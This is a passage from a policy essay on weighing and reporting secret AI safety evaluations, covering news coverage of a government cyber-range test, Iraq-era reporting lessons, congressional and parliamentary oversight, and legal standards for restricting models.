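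The alternative is to include the result as testimony and state that outsiders can't check it. The main argument for this is that leaving such results out biases the evidence, because testers are more likely to withhold details when a capability is dangerous. Suppose an agency runs 20 tests and publishes the 15 in which the model did nothing alarming. It announces that the other five found dangerous capabilities, but withholds the details. Reviewers who counted only checkable results would report that no test had found a danger.

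A supporter of exclusion could reply that agencies also keep results secret for dull or embarrassing reasons, so secrecy doesn't show that a result is alarming. That is a good reason not to guess at results an agency has never announced, but a weaker reason to ignore results it has announced. For a review that officials will act on, it is probably better to include the announced findings and label them as testimony. Exclusion makes more sense when researchers combine many studies into a single number, because readers can't tell from that number which findings were testimony.

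### What the International AI Safety Report does

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on advanced AI and has an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used evidence published before December 2025, so a classified result could enter only if somebody had published something about it, but they accepted companies' own safety reports. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), writers may use sources without peer review if they are of high quality, and must acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. If the disagreement rested on classified evidence, they presumably couldn't explain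 it there.

In the 2026 edition, an asterisk marks any reference that an AI company published or that has a majority of authors from such companies. This alerts readers to a possible conflict of interest but doesn't show whether anyone can check the result. Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2 has an asterisk even though anyone can download the model, while a government test that outsiders can't repeat would not get one. AISI, which runs such tests, also provides part of the report's secretariat, although the writers had full discretion over the content. The report could add a second symbol for results that outsiders can't repeat.

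Bengio and colleagues identify the source of a finding less consistently in their prose than in their references. On hacking, they write that "one AI developer reported" that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, so readers can see that this is the company's claim. On biology, they describe a study in which AI systems helped people substantially more than the internet alone did with tasks that stand in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Only the asterisk and the reference number show that the study comes from Anthropic's report on its own models.

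Bengio and colleagues are better at recording what is missing. They explain that data on biological and chemical risks is often classified, particularly when it concerns states' use of AI, and that some evaluators withhold their results. They don't guess what the missing results would show, and say it is unclear whether existing evaluations understate or overstate the risk. They also mention a study of novices that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped fund but had not yet reported, so readers can notice if the results never appear.

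### Citing a secret result and pooling it with open ones

A scientist who cites a confidential finding should attribute it in the sentence itself. "AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed the range" is better than "Mythos Preview can take over a network". The citation should also give the model version and the date, and state what the agency withheld, why, and whether anyone outside the agency has checked any of it. Citing the agency's own statement is safer than citing a news story, and the scientist should save a copy in case the agency changes the page.

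Pooling such findings with other studies needs more care. Researchers often combine studies in a weighted average, where each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to have moved the result. Suppose three open studies find that AI raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by 4, 6 and 8 percentage points, each with a standard error of 6. A secret government study finds a gain of 30 points, with a standard error of 4.

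| What goes into the average | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The three open studies | 6 points | −1 to 13 |
| All four, taking the secret study at face value | 16 points | 11 to 21 |
| All four, allowing for hidden faults in the secret study | 7 points | 0.5 to 14 |

Including the secret study changes the average effect from uncertain to clear. But the 16-point average describes neither the open studies nor the secret one well. Their results differ by far more than chance would explain, which a reader who saw only the average would not know.

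The last row assumes that faults nobody can inspect might typically have shifted the secret result by 15 points in either direction. The researcher therefore adds 15² to the square of that study's standard error, which cuts the study's weight by more than nine-tenths. The 15 is a guess, and using 5 instead would give an estimate of 11 points. It is therefore best to present the open studies as the main result, and also show how the estimate changes under several assumptions about the secret one.

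Researchers also need to know whether the studies are separate. If two agencies describe the same runs, averaging their results counts the same evidence twice. Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, which includes AISI's scores, would be easier to interpret if readers could also see a version without them.

### Which conclusion would fall?

Scientists should also tell readers which conclusions would no longer follow if the secret result were wrong. *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, similarly requires American intelligence analysts to explain how far a judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, what would make them more or less certain of it.

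A simple way to test how much a claim depends on a source is to remove the source and see what evidence is left. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone. They cite three sources, two of which have asterisks. The third is a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. That is good evidence that the model knows a lot about virology, but the test did not compare people using AI with people using the internet, so without the two asterisked sources the claim about extra help would lose most of its support.

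Bengio and colleagues warn that larger studies are needed and report that earlier studies found little or no effect. But an official would have learned more from a sentence saying that the conclusion depended mainly on companies' own evidence.

### Two headlines from one evaluation

In April 2026, two technology news sites covered AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview and gave readers very different impressions. Computing published *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, and Digit published *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* by Quinn. Both articles gave the main figures, including the three complete attacks in ten attempts, but they differed in what else they included from AISI's post.

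| What AISI wrote | Computing | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack | Yes | Yes |
| Its performance was still improving as it got more computing power | Yes | Yes |
| The testers directed the model and gave it network access | Yes | No |
| It failed the Cooling Tower range, where it got stuck in ordinary IT systems | No | Yes |
| AISI could not be sure that it could attack well-defended systems | No | Yes |
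| The ranges had no active defenders | No | No |

Computing's headline, which put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, relied on the first row. The word is defensible, since no earlier model had finished the range, but it appears in neither AISI's post nor the body of the article. The quotation marks make the headline writer's word look like AISI's.

Computing also quoted two people from security companies, which can gain customers from alarm about hacking. One said AISI now thought AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months, twice the pace recorded months earlier. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November and 4.7 months in February, an increase in pace of about 1.7 times. The person quoted may have been rounding, but Computing could have given AISI's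 own figures.

Digit's headline relied on AISI's uncertainty about well-defended systems and on the Cooling Tower failure. Quinn wrote that researchers found the model's performance "fell short of the AI‑doomsday scenario Anthropic initially implied", but AISI made no such comparison. AISI was uncertain because it had not tested the model against a well-defended network, not because the model had failed such a test.

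Quinn noted that AISI couldn't tell from the model's failure on Cooling Tower whether it was good at attacking industrial equipment. But he also took the failure as a sign that the model lacked some of the skills needed for complex networks. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version had succeeded on Cooling Tower, an update that anyone still relying on Quinn's article needed.

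Neither article mentioned that the ranges had no active defenders, a fact that would have helped readers reconcile the two headlines. "AI takes over practice network with no defenders in 3 of 10 tries" would have been accurate and short enough for a headline.

### The New York Times and Iraq's weapons

*The Times and Iraq*, an editors' note published in The New York Times on 26 May 2004, reviewed the paper's coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons programmes. The editors were proud of much of the coverage but described several failures that reporters covering secret AI findings could repeat.

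Many of the flawed articles relied on Iraqi informants, defectors and exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials who favoured intervention often "eagerly confirmed" their accounts. Officials later admitted they had sometimes fallen for misinformation from these exiles, so a reporter who quoted an exile and an official may have had only one source. A similar problem could arise with AI, because a developer that wants its model to sound powerful and an official who wants more authority over it can both benefit from the same alarming story.

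The Times also followed up poorly on its stories. In December 2001 it ran a front-page article about a defector who said he had worked on secret weapons sites. In early 2004 American officials took him back to Iraq to point out the sites, and found no evidence that anyone had used them for weapons programmes. Knight Ridder, another newspaper company, reported this a week before the note, but The Times had not told its readers. In April 2003 it reported an Iraqi scientist's claim that Iraq had destroyed illicit weapons just before the war, but it never followed up on whether he was truthful.

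When the paper did report doubts, it gave them much less prominence than the original claims. On 8 September 2002 the lead article reported that Iraq was seeking aluminium tubes for its nuclear programme, a claim that inspectors later rejected. The first hints of doubt came 1,700 words into the 3,600-word article. Five days later, reporters learned that the intelligence agencies disagreed about the tubes. They reported this deep in an article on page A13, under a headline that gave no sign of a change. When international inspectors challenged the claim in January, the story ran on page A10. The Austin Chronicle's *Too Little, Late at 'Times'* (2004) reports that the editors' note also ran on page A10.

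The tubes story is the closest parallel to a confidential AI finding because it came from what the editors called the best American intelligence sources available, not from exiles. A reporter who checked only for suspicious motives could have missed the problem. Asking which agencies disagreed, and why, would have been more useful.

People at the paper disagreed about the causes and extent of the failure. The editors thought their predecessors had perhaps been too keen on scoops. *Former Editor Rejects Thrust of N.Y. Times Note* (Getlin, 2004) reports that Howell Raines, executive editor at the time, denied this. The paper's public editor, Daniel Okrent, was harsher than the note. CJR's *Okrent Lays Down a Challenge* (2004) quotes his view that the coverage had left readers with an "unmistakable" impression that Iraq had or was acquiring a frightening arsenal. An editor who checks each article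 separately can miss a cumulative effect like this.

Editors of online publications can avoid some of these mistakes with fairly little effort. They can set a date to revisit any story that relies on secret evidence, and add later doubts to the top of the original article, where people who find it through a search will see them.

### Rules for anonymous sources

The Associated Press (AP) and Reuters both restrict the use of unnamed sources. AP (2024) allows material from them only if it is information, not opinion or speculation. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* adds that the information must be vital to the story and available only on condition of anonymity, and that the source must be reliable and in a position to know. Managers must approve its use, and AP routinely requires more than one independent source.

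Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows a story based on a single unnamed source in exceptional cases, if the source is trusted and has direct knowledge and the story receives special authorisation. Reuters also tells its journalists to weigh a source's track record, position and motive, to be explicit about what they don't know, and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. A reporter testing a claim that a model is uniquely dangerous could start by asking whether another model can do the same thing.

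AP's distinction between information and opinion also helps here. The unnamed official who told Politico about the NSA's part in the Fable 5 dispute gave information that another source might confirm. The same official's claim of "proof" was a judgement, and readers did not know who had made it or exactly what Amazon's findings were supposed to prove.

These rules are designed for unnamed people, but a confidential finding often comes from a named official who cites evidence nobody else can see. When Jeffrey Kessler defended the Fable 5 decision to a House committee, readers could hold him accountable for his words, but they could not check the evaluation he cited.

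Editors could apply the rules for unnamed sources to unseen evidence. The reporter would find out whether the official describing the evaluation had read it or only a summary, and look for a second person with independent knowledge of the evidence. The story would explain why the evidence was secret, and a senior editor would approve the story.

### Questions to ask an agency

- What did you compare the result with: an older model, a human expert, or a model that anyone can already use?
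- How many attempts did the model make, how many succeeded, and what other tests did you run?
- Which version of the model did you test, and which safeguards were on?
- Did anyone who saw the evidence disagree, and about what?
- What result would have changed your conclusion, and what would change it now?
- What are you withholding, and is it because of classification, an agreement with a company, or your own choice?

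An agency can usually answer these questions without revealing a working attack or a test question. If it declines, the reporter can list the unanswered questions and say whether the law forbids answering them. If officials are free to answer and still can't name any result that would change their minds, that is worth reporting.

### Rewriting two sentences

Computing's headline could become an opening sentence like this:

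> The UK AI Security Institute says that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to take over a simulated company network that had no active defenders, and that it was the first model to do so. The institute did not publish the logs that would let others check the count.

Quinn's sentence about the "AI‑doomsday scenario" could become:

The UK AI Security Institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview can attack well-defended systems, because the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders. It also did not publish the logs outsiders would need to learn why the model failed a second test.

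A reporter covering a result from the NSA's classified benchmark might not know how many attempts were made or what the test network was like. The reporter should then say that the agency did not disclose these details, because many readers won't notice that they are missing.

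## How legislators can act on evidence they cannot publish

Legislators can sometimes see evidence that scientists and journalists can't, but they may then be unable to explain a vote that depends on it. Unlike the others, they can also change the rules on what agencies keep secret.

### What members of Congress can see and repeat

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because they hold elected office, but their staff do. Members can learn of a secret finding in several ways.

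| Channel | What members can check | What they may say in public |
|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | Whether officials can answer questions, but rarely the documents behind the answers | That it took place, and whether it satisfied them |
| Cleared committee staff | Drafts, logs and internal documents, if the agency hands them over | What the agency clears or the committee formally releases |
| Required report with a secret annex | Whether the public part matches the annex | Everything in the public part |
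| Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit | Whether the agency's claims match its records | The public version of the audit |
| Inspector general | Who changed a report, and whether anyone punished dissent | What the inspector general publishes |

A closed briefing is the fastest way to show legislators secret evidence, but usually the weakest, because members hear only the agency's side and may have no technical adviser in the room. Staff can do much more if they have enough time and documents. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff worked through more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's interrogation of detainees. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which contradicted much of what the CIA had said about the programme's results. The full report, more than ten times as long, stayed secret.

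Access to classified evidence helps only if legislators read it. Before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, members could read the classified estimate in which government specialists rejected the claim that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the estimate's five-page summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had pressed for a public version. The CIA produced one that left out much of the dissent, and secrecy rules kept Graham from telling voters what was missing.

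The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But a member's own chamber can still punish them for this, so most members only hint. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He was referring to the bulk collection of phone records, but the public could do little with the hint until Edward Snowden leaked the details two years later.

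The House Intelligence Committee can vote to publish classified material, and if the president objects within five days, the full House can decide. In January 2018 the committee's Republican majority voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. The FBI warned of "material omissions of fact", and the Democrats' reply came out three weeks after the memo. If Congress used this power for an AI finding, it would be fairer to publish both sides' accounts on the same day.

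The GAO has shown that an auditor can report usefully on secret test results. In October 2018 it published a review of cyber tests on American weapons. Pentagon testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems under development that they tested. In one case, two people took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. The GAO did not name any of the weapons. It could describe results from the NSA's classified benchmark in a similar way if the NSA gave it access.

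Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. The first omission matters more, because Congress can ask the GAO for an audit whatever the order says. Jurisdiction is also split between the intelligence and armed services committees, which oversee the NSA, and the science and commerce committees, which oversee CAISSI. The members who know most about AI testing may therefore be absent when the NSA explains a result.

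### The two British committees

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. They can see secret material from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the three main intelligence agencies, although ministers can refuse some requests. Before the committee publishes a report, the prime minister can make it leave out anything that would harm the agencies' work. The committee marks these omissions with asterisks so readers can see where they are.

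The prime minister can also delay a report. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019 and wanted to publish it before the December election. He did not clear it until the day after the vote, and it came out in July 2020, after Parliament had appointed a new committee.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee works mostly in public. Its members can quote what witnesses tell them there, but they have no regular access to classified material. In May 2024 it called on the next government to name any developers that had refused to let AISI test their models before release. A member of the Intelligence and Security Committee who learned such a name from secret evidence could not have repeated it.

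AISI belongs to the science department, so Parliament's science and intelligence committees could both fail to examine a secret AISI finding. The science committee oversees the department but might not see the evidence. The intelligence committee is equipped to see it, but was set up mainly to oversee the intelligence agencies. Parliament could let a few members of the science committee see classified AISI findings under the intelligence committee's rules.

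### The fight over the American framework

The White House's framework for testing AI models would show outsiders which models the government examines and on what terms, though it is not itself a safety finding. Members of both parties had complained about secrecy before the framework existed. In June Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked its Republican chairman for a hearing with administration officials. Minority members often have to make such requests because the majority normally controls hearings and subpoenas.

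In a letter his office released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He also praised the NSA's expertise and said the two agencies should work together. He evidently thought the government could publish some research and keep other work classified.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for the government's criteria for restricting a model, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they also asked whether independent experts could take part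 in the benchmarking.

The next day officials went over the framework with selected companies. Sources told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" clearly. If so, developers still could not tell whether it covers their models if the text were published, though people could see that the definitions were vague.

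The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking, and that the framework appears to be unclassified because officials had shown it to private companies. The second argument is weaker because companies can employ people with security clearances.

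On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to release the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public.

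The lawsuit then produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they showed little beyond the names of two White House officials involved in the discussions. According to The Information, the two sides also reached an agreement over the documents in September.

In early October Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a letter asking whether industry had shaped the framework, as Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. Li (2026) describes the letter in more detail on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The senators cited press reports that a draft from May would have required a 60-day government evaluation and let officials block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to those reports, officials made the process voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.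 The senators asked to receive the drafts and records of contacts with companies by 19 October. They also asked what the tests measure and what happens when a model fails.

On 30 October the government refused to release its framework for pre-release AI review. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a list of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that officials withheld in full. One is a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July, another is a draft executive order, and the other 28 are messages to AI companies about the "trusted partners" allowed to use a covered model before its release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

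### The case for withholding it, and the case against

The government gave four legal reasons for the refusal. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some of the material, and that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also claimed protection for legal advice, internal deliberations and communications with the president, because officials may speak less frankly if they expect to read their words in the news.

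Officials can also argue that nothing in the June order requires them to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out. The White House distinguishes the arrangement from regulation. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it said in June, according to PBS News, because that would chill free speech and innovation. A company that dislikes the terms can in principle decline them.

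The reasons for secrecy are strongest for the partner lists. Publishing the names would reveal companies' customers and could also help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to hack to get an unreleased model. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

Neither reason obviously applies to a definition of "covered frontier model" or the length of a review. The claim that the framework is classified also needs explaining, since the White House official implied in August that it was not. Officials may have meant that only part of it was unclassified, or they may have classified it later. The rules sometimes allow a document to be classified even after someone has requested it.

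Critics also doubt that the process is voluntary in practice, because two months earlier the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that officials were building a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor noted that companies left out of the meeting would have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, warns that the administration could use secret rules to favour some companies over others.

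On balance, the critics have the better case for releasing most of the framework with the sensitive parts blacked out. The government says it can't separate any releasable text from the rest. That would be surprising for a document that describes a procedure, but only someone who has read the seven pages can tell whether the claim is true, and a judge can ask to see them in private.

### What a law could require

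Congress could avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance what an agency must disclose when it acts on a secret finding.

**A public summary by a deadline.** The law could require an agency to state publicly what it found, what it compared the result with, how confident it is and who disagreed. The five senators gave officials 30 days to reply to their letter, but that would be too slow for an emergency order. The government imposed and lifted the controls on Fable 5 within 18 days. A week might be realistic for a one-page summary. An inspector general should confirm that the public and secret versions match, to prevent a summary as misleading as the CIA's paper on Iraq. Agencies often miss reporting deadlines, so the law could make the order lapse if no summary appears in time.

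An agency can tell developers and the public what kind of ability leads to a restriction while keeping the test questions and the exact pass mark secret. OpenAI's public definition of a "Critical" cyber risk, for example, helps nobody carry out an attack. Critics could argue about whether the standard is sensible without seeing the test.

**Legislators could give the developer a right of reply.** The five senators asked what notice companies would get, whether they could submit technical evidence and how they could appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. A right of reply would have helped with Fable 5, because Anthropic had evidence about other models on the night of the order. In an emergency, the developer could reply within days after the order instead of before it. But this right mainly catches false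 alarms, because a developer has little reason to object if an agency wrongly concludes that its model is safe.

A panel with security clearances can review the evidence and catch both kinds of mistake. It would be more independent if congressional leaders of both parties chose its members, and more useful if it had to publish its vote. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the DES cipher in 1978, but its public summary explained too little to settle suspicions about it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science but stopped funding it in 1995, and now has less technical help of its own. A new office like it could staff the panel.

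An order about an AI model should probably expire after a short time unless the agency renews it, since the model may soon be out of date. Making the agency justify each renewal also gives it a reason to keep testing. But renewal can become a habit. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The law could therefore require new evidence for each renewal.

Letting a single order expire is also safer than letting a whole programme expire. The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information lapsed in September 2025. Congress restored it about six weeks later, then extended it twice for short periods. Protect Democracy's lawyers describe a senator holding up a longer extension over unrelated policy changes. An AI order that needed a vote in Congress to continue could lapse for a similar reason, however strong the evidence.

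### Asking a judge to look at the evidence

Courts have some experience with secret evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond, but it did not give Ralls a right to the classified evidence. An AI developer could rely on this ruling, but the ruling would help little if almost all the evidence were secret.

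A judge who sees secret evidence normally hears only the government explain it. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can challenge the evidence on behalf of the party that isn't allowed to see it. But once the advocate has seen the evidence, they can't freely discuss it with that party, whose engineers may be the people best able to find a flaw in it. A judge in an AI case would probably also need a technical expert with a security clearance.

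Judges can work quickly when a law requires it. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can start some wiretaps in an emergency but must apply to a court within seven days. Congress could allow an emergency AI order on the same terms.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates objected that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate part that would override some state laws.

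A good argument for a demanding standard is that an order to block a model can cost its developer and customers a great deal, and that officials may have political motives. A judge would have pressed the government for its evidence on Fable 5, and the bypass that Amazon found would probably not have met the standard. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule, since the government has blocked its products once, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

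The main problem is the word "imminent". A test can show what a model can do, but it seldom shows that somebody is about to use it to cause a catastrophe. In AISI's December tests, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened practice network in every completed run, but that would not show that a catastrophic attack was near. If the developer plans to let people download the model, officials could be unable to act until it was too late to withdraw it.

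Other proposals would have the government act earlier. In September a group of organisations asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, list the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, among those that might pass. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency would still need a rule for results it has to keep secret.

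### Matching the order to the evidence

A single standard for every order will be too strict for a short delay or too lax for a permanent ban. American courts already require more for longer orders. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts at most 14 days. A longer injunction requires notice and a hearing, and a permanent one normally follows a full decision on the case.

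Suppose an agency tells a congressional committee that Model Y, due for release next week, can break into water systems. The committee could take three steps, each stricter than the last. A step has a net benefit B if the danger is real and causes a loss C if it isn't. The step is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds C/(B + C).

| Step | Extra benefit if the danger is real | Extra loss if it isn't | Probability needed |
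|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the release for 14 days | $60 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Then limit the model to vetted customers for 90 days | $80 million | $80 million | 50% |
| Then ban it permanently | $20 million | $180 million | 90% |

The ban needs the strongest evidence because it adds little protection and is hard to undo. By the time anyone discovers a mistake, customers will have switched to other models and the developer may have dismissed the team.

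In the earlier worked example, a positive test from an agency that might have announced a danger whatever the result raised a reader's belief to 49%. That would justify only a 14-day delay. During the delay, a cleared panel compares the agency's statement with the logs. If they match, belief rises to 64%, which is enough to justify limiting the model to vetted customers. If they don't, the delay ends.

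During the next 90 days, another laboratory runs an independent test with the same error rates. A positive result would raise belief in the finding to 94% and could justify a ban. A negative result would lower it to about 16%, in which case the agency should lift the restrictions.

The figures are invented, and legislators would not write percentages like these into a law, but they could write in the same sequence of steps. An agency could impose a short delay based on its own evidence, but it would need a panel's confirmation to extend the delay and would have to convince a court before making it permanent. If a court demanded near-certainty from the start, the agency could not impose even the 14-day delay, which in this example is worth $19 million on average.

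The numbers change if Model Y is downloadable, because nobody can recall it after release. If a delay in that case had a benefit of $180 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 10%. The White House's framework reportedly excludes downloadable models.
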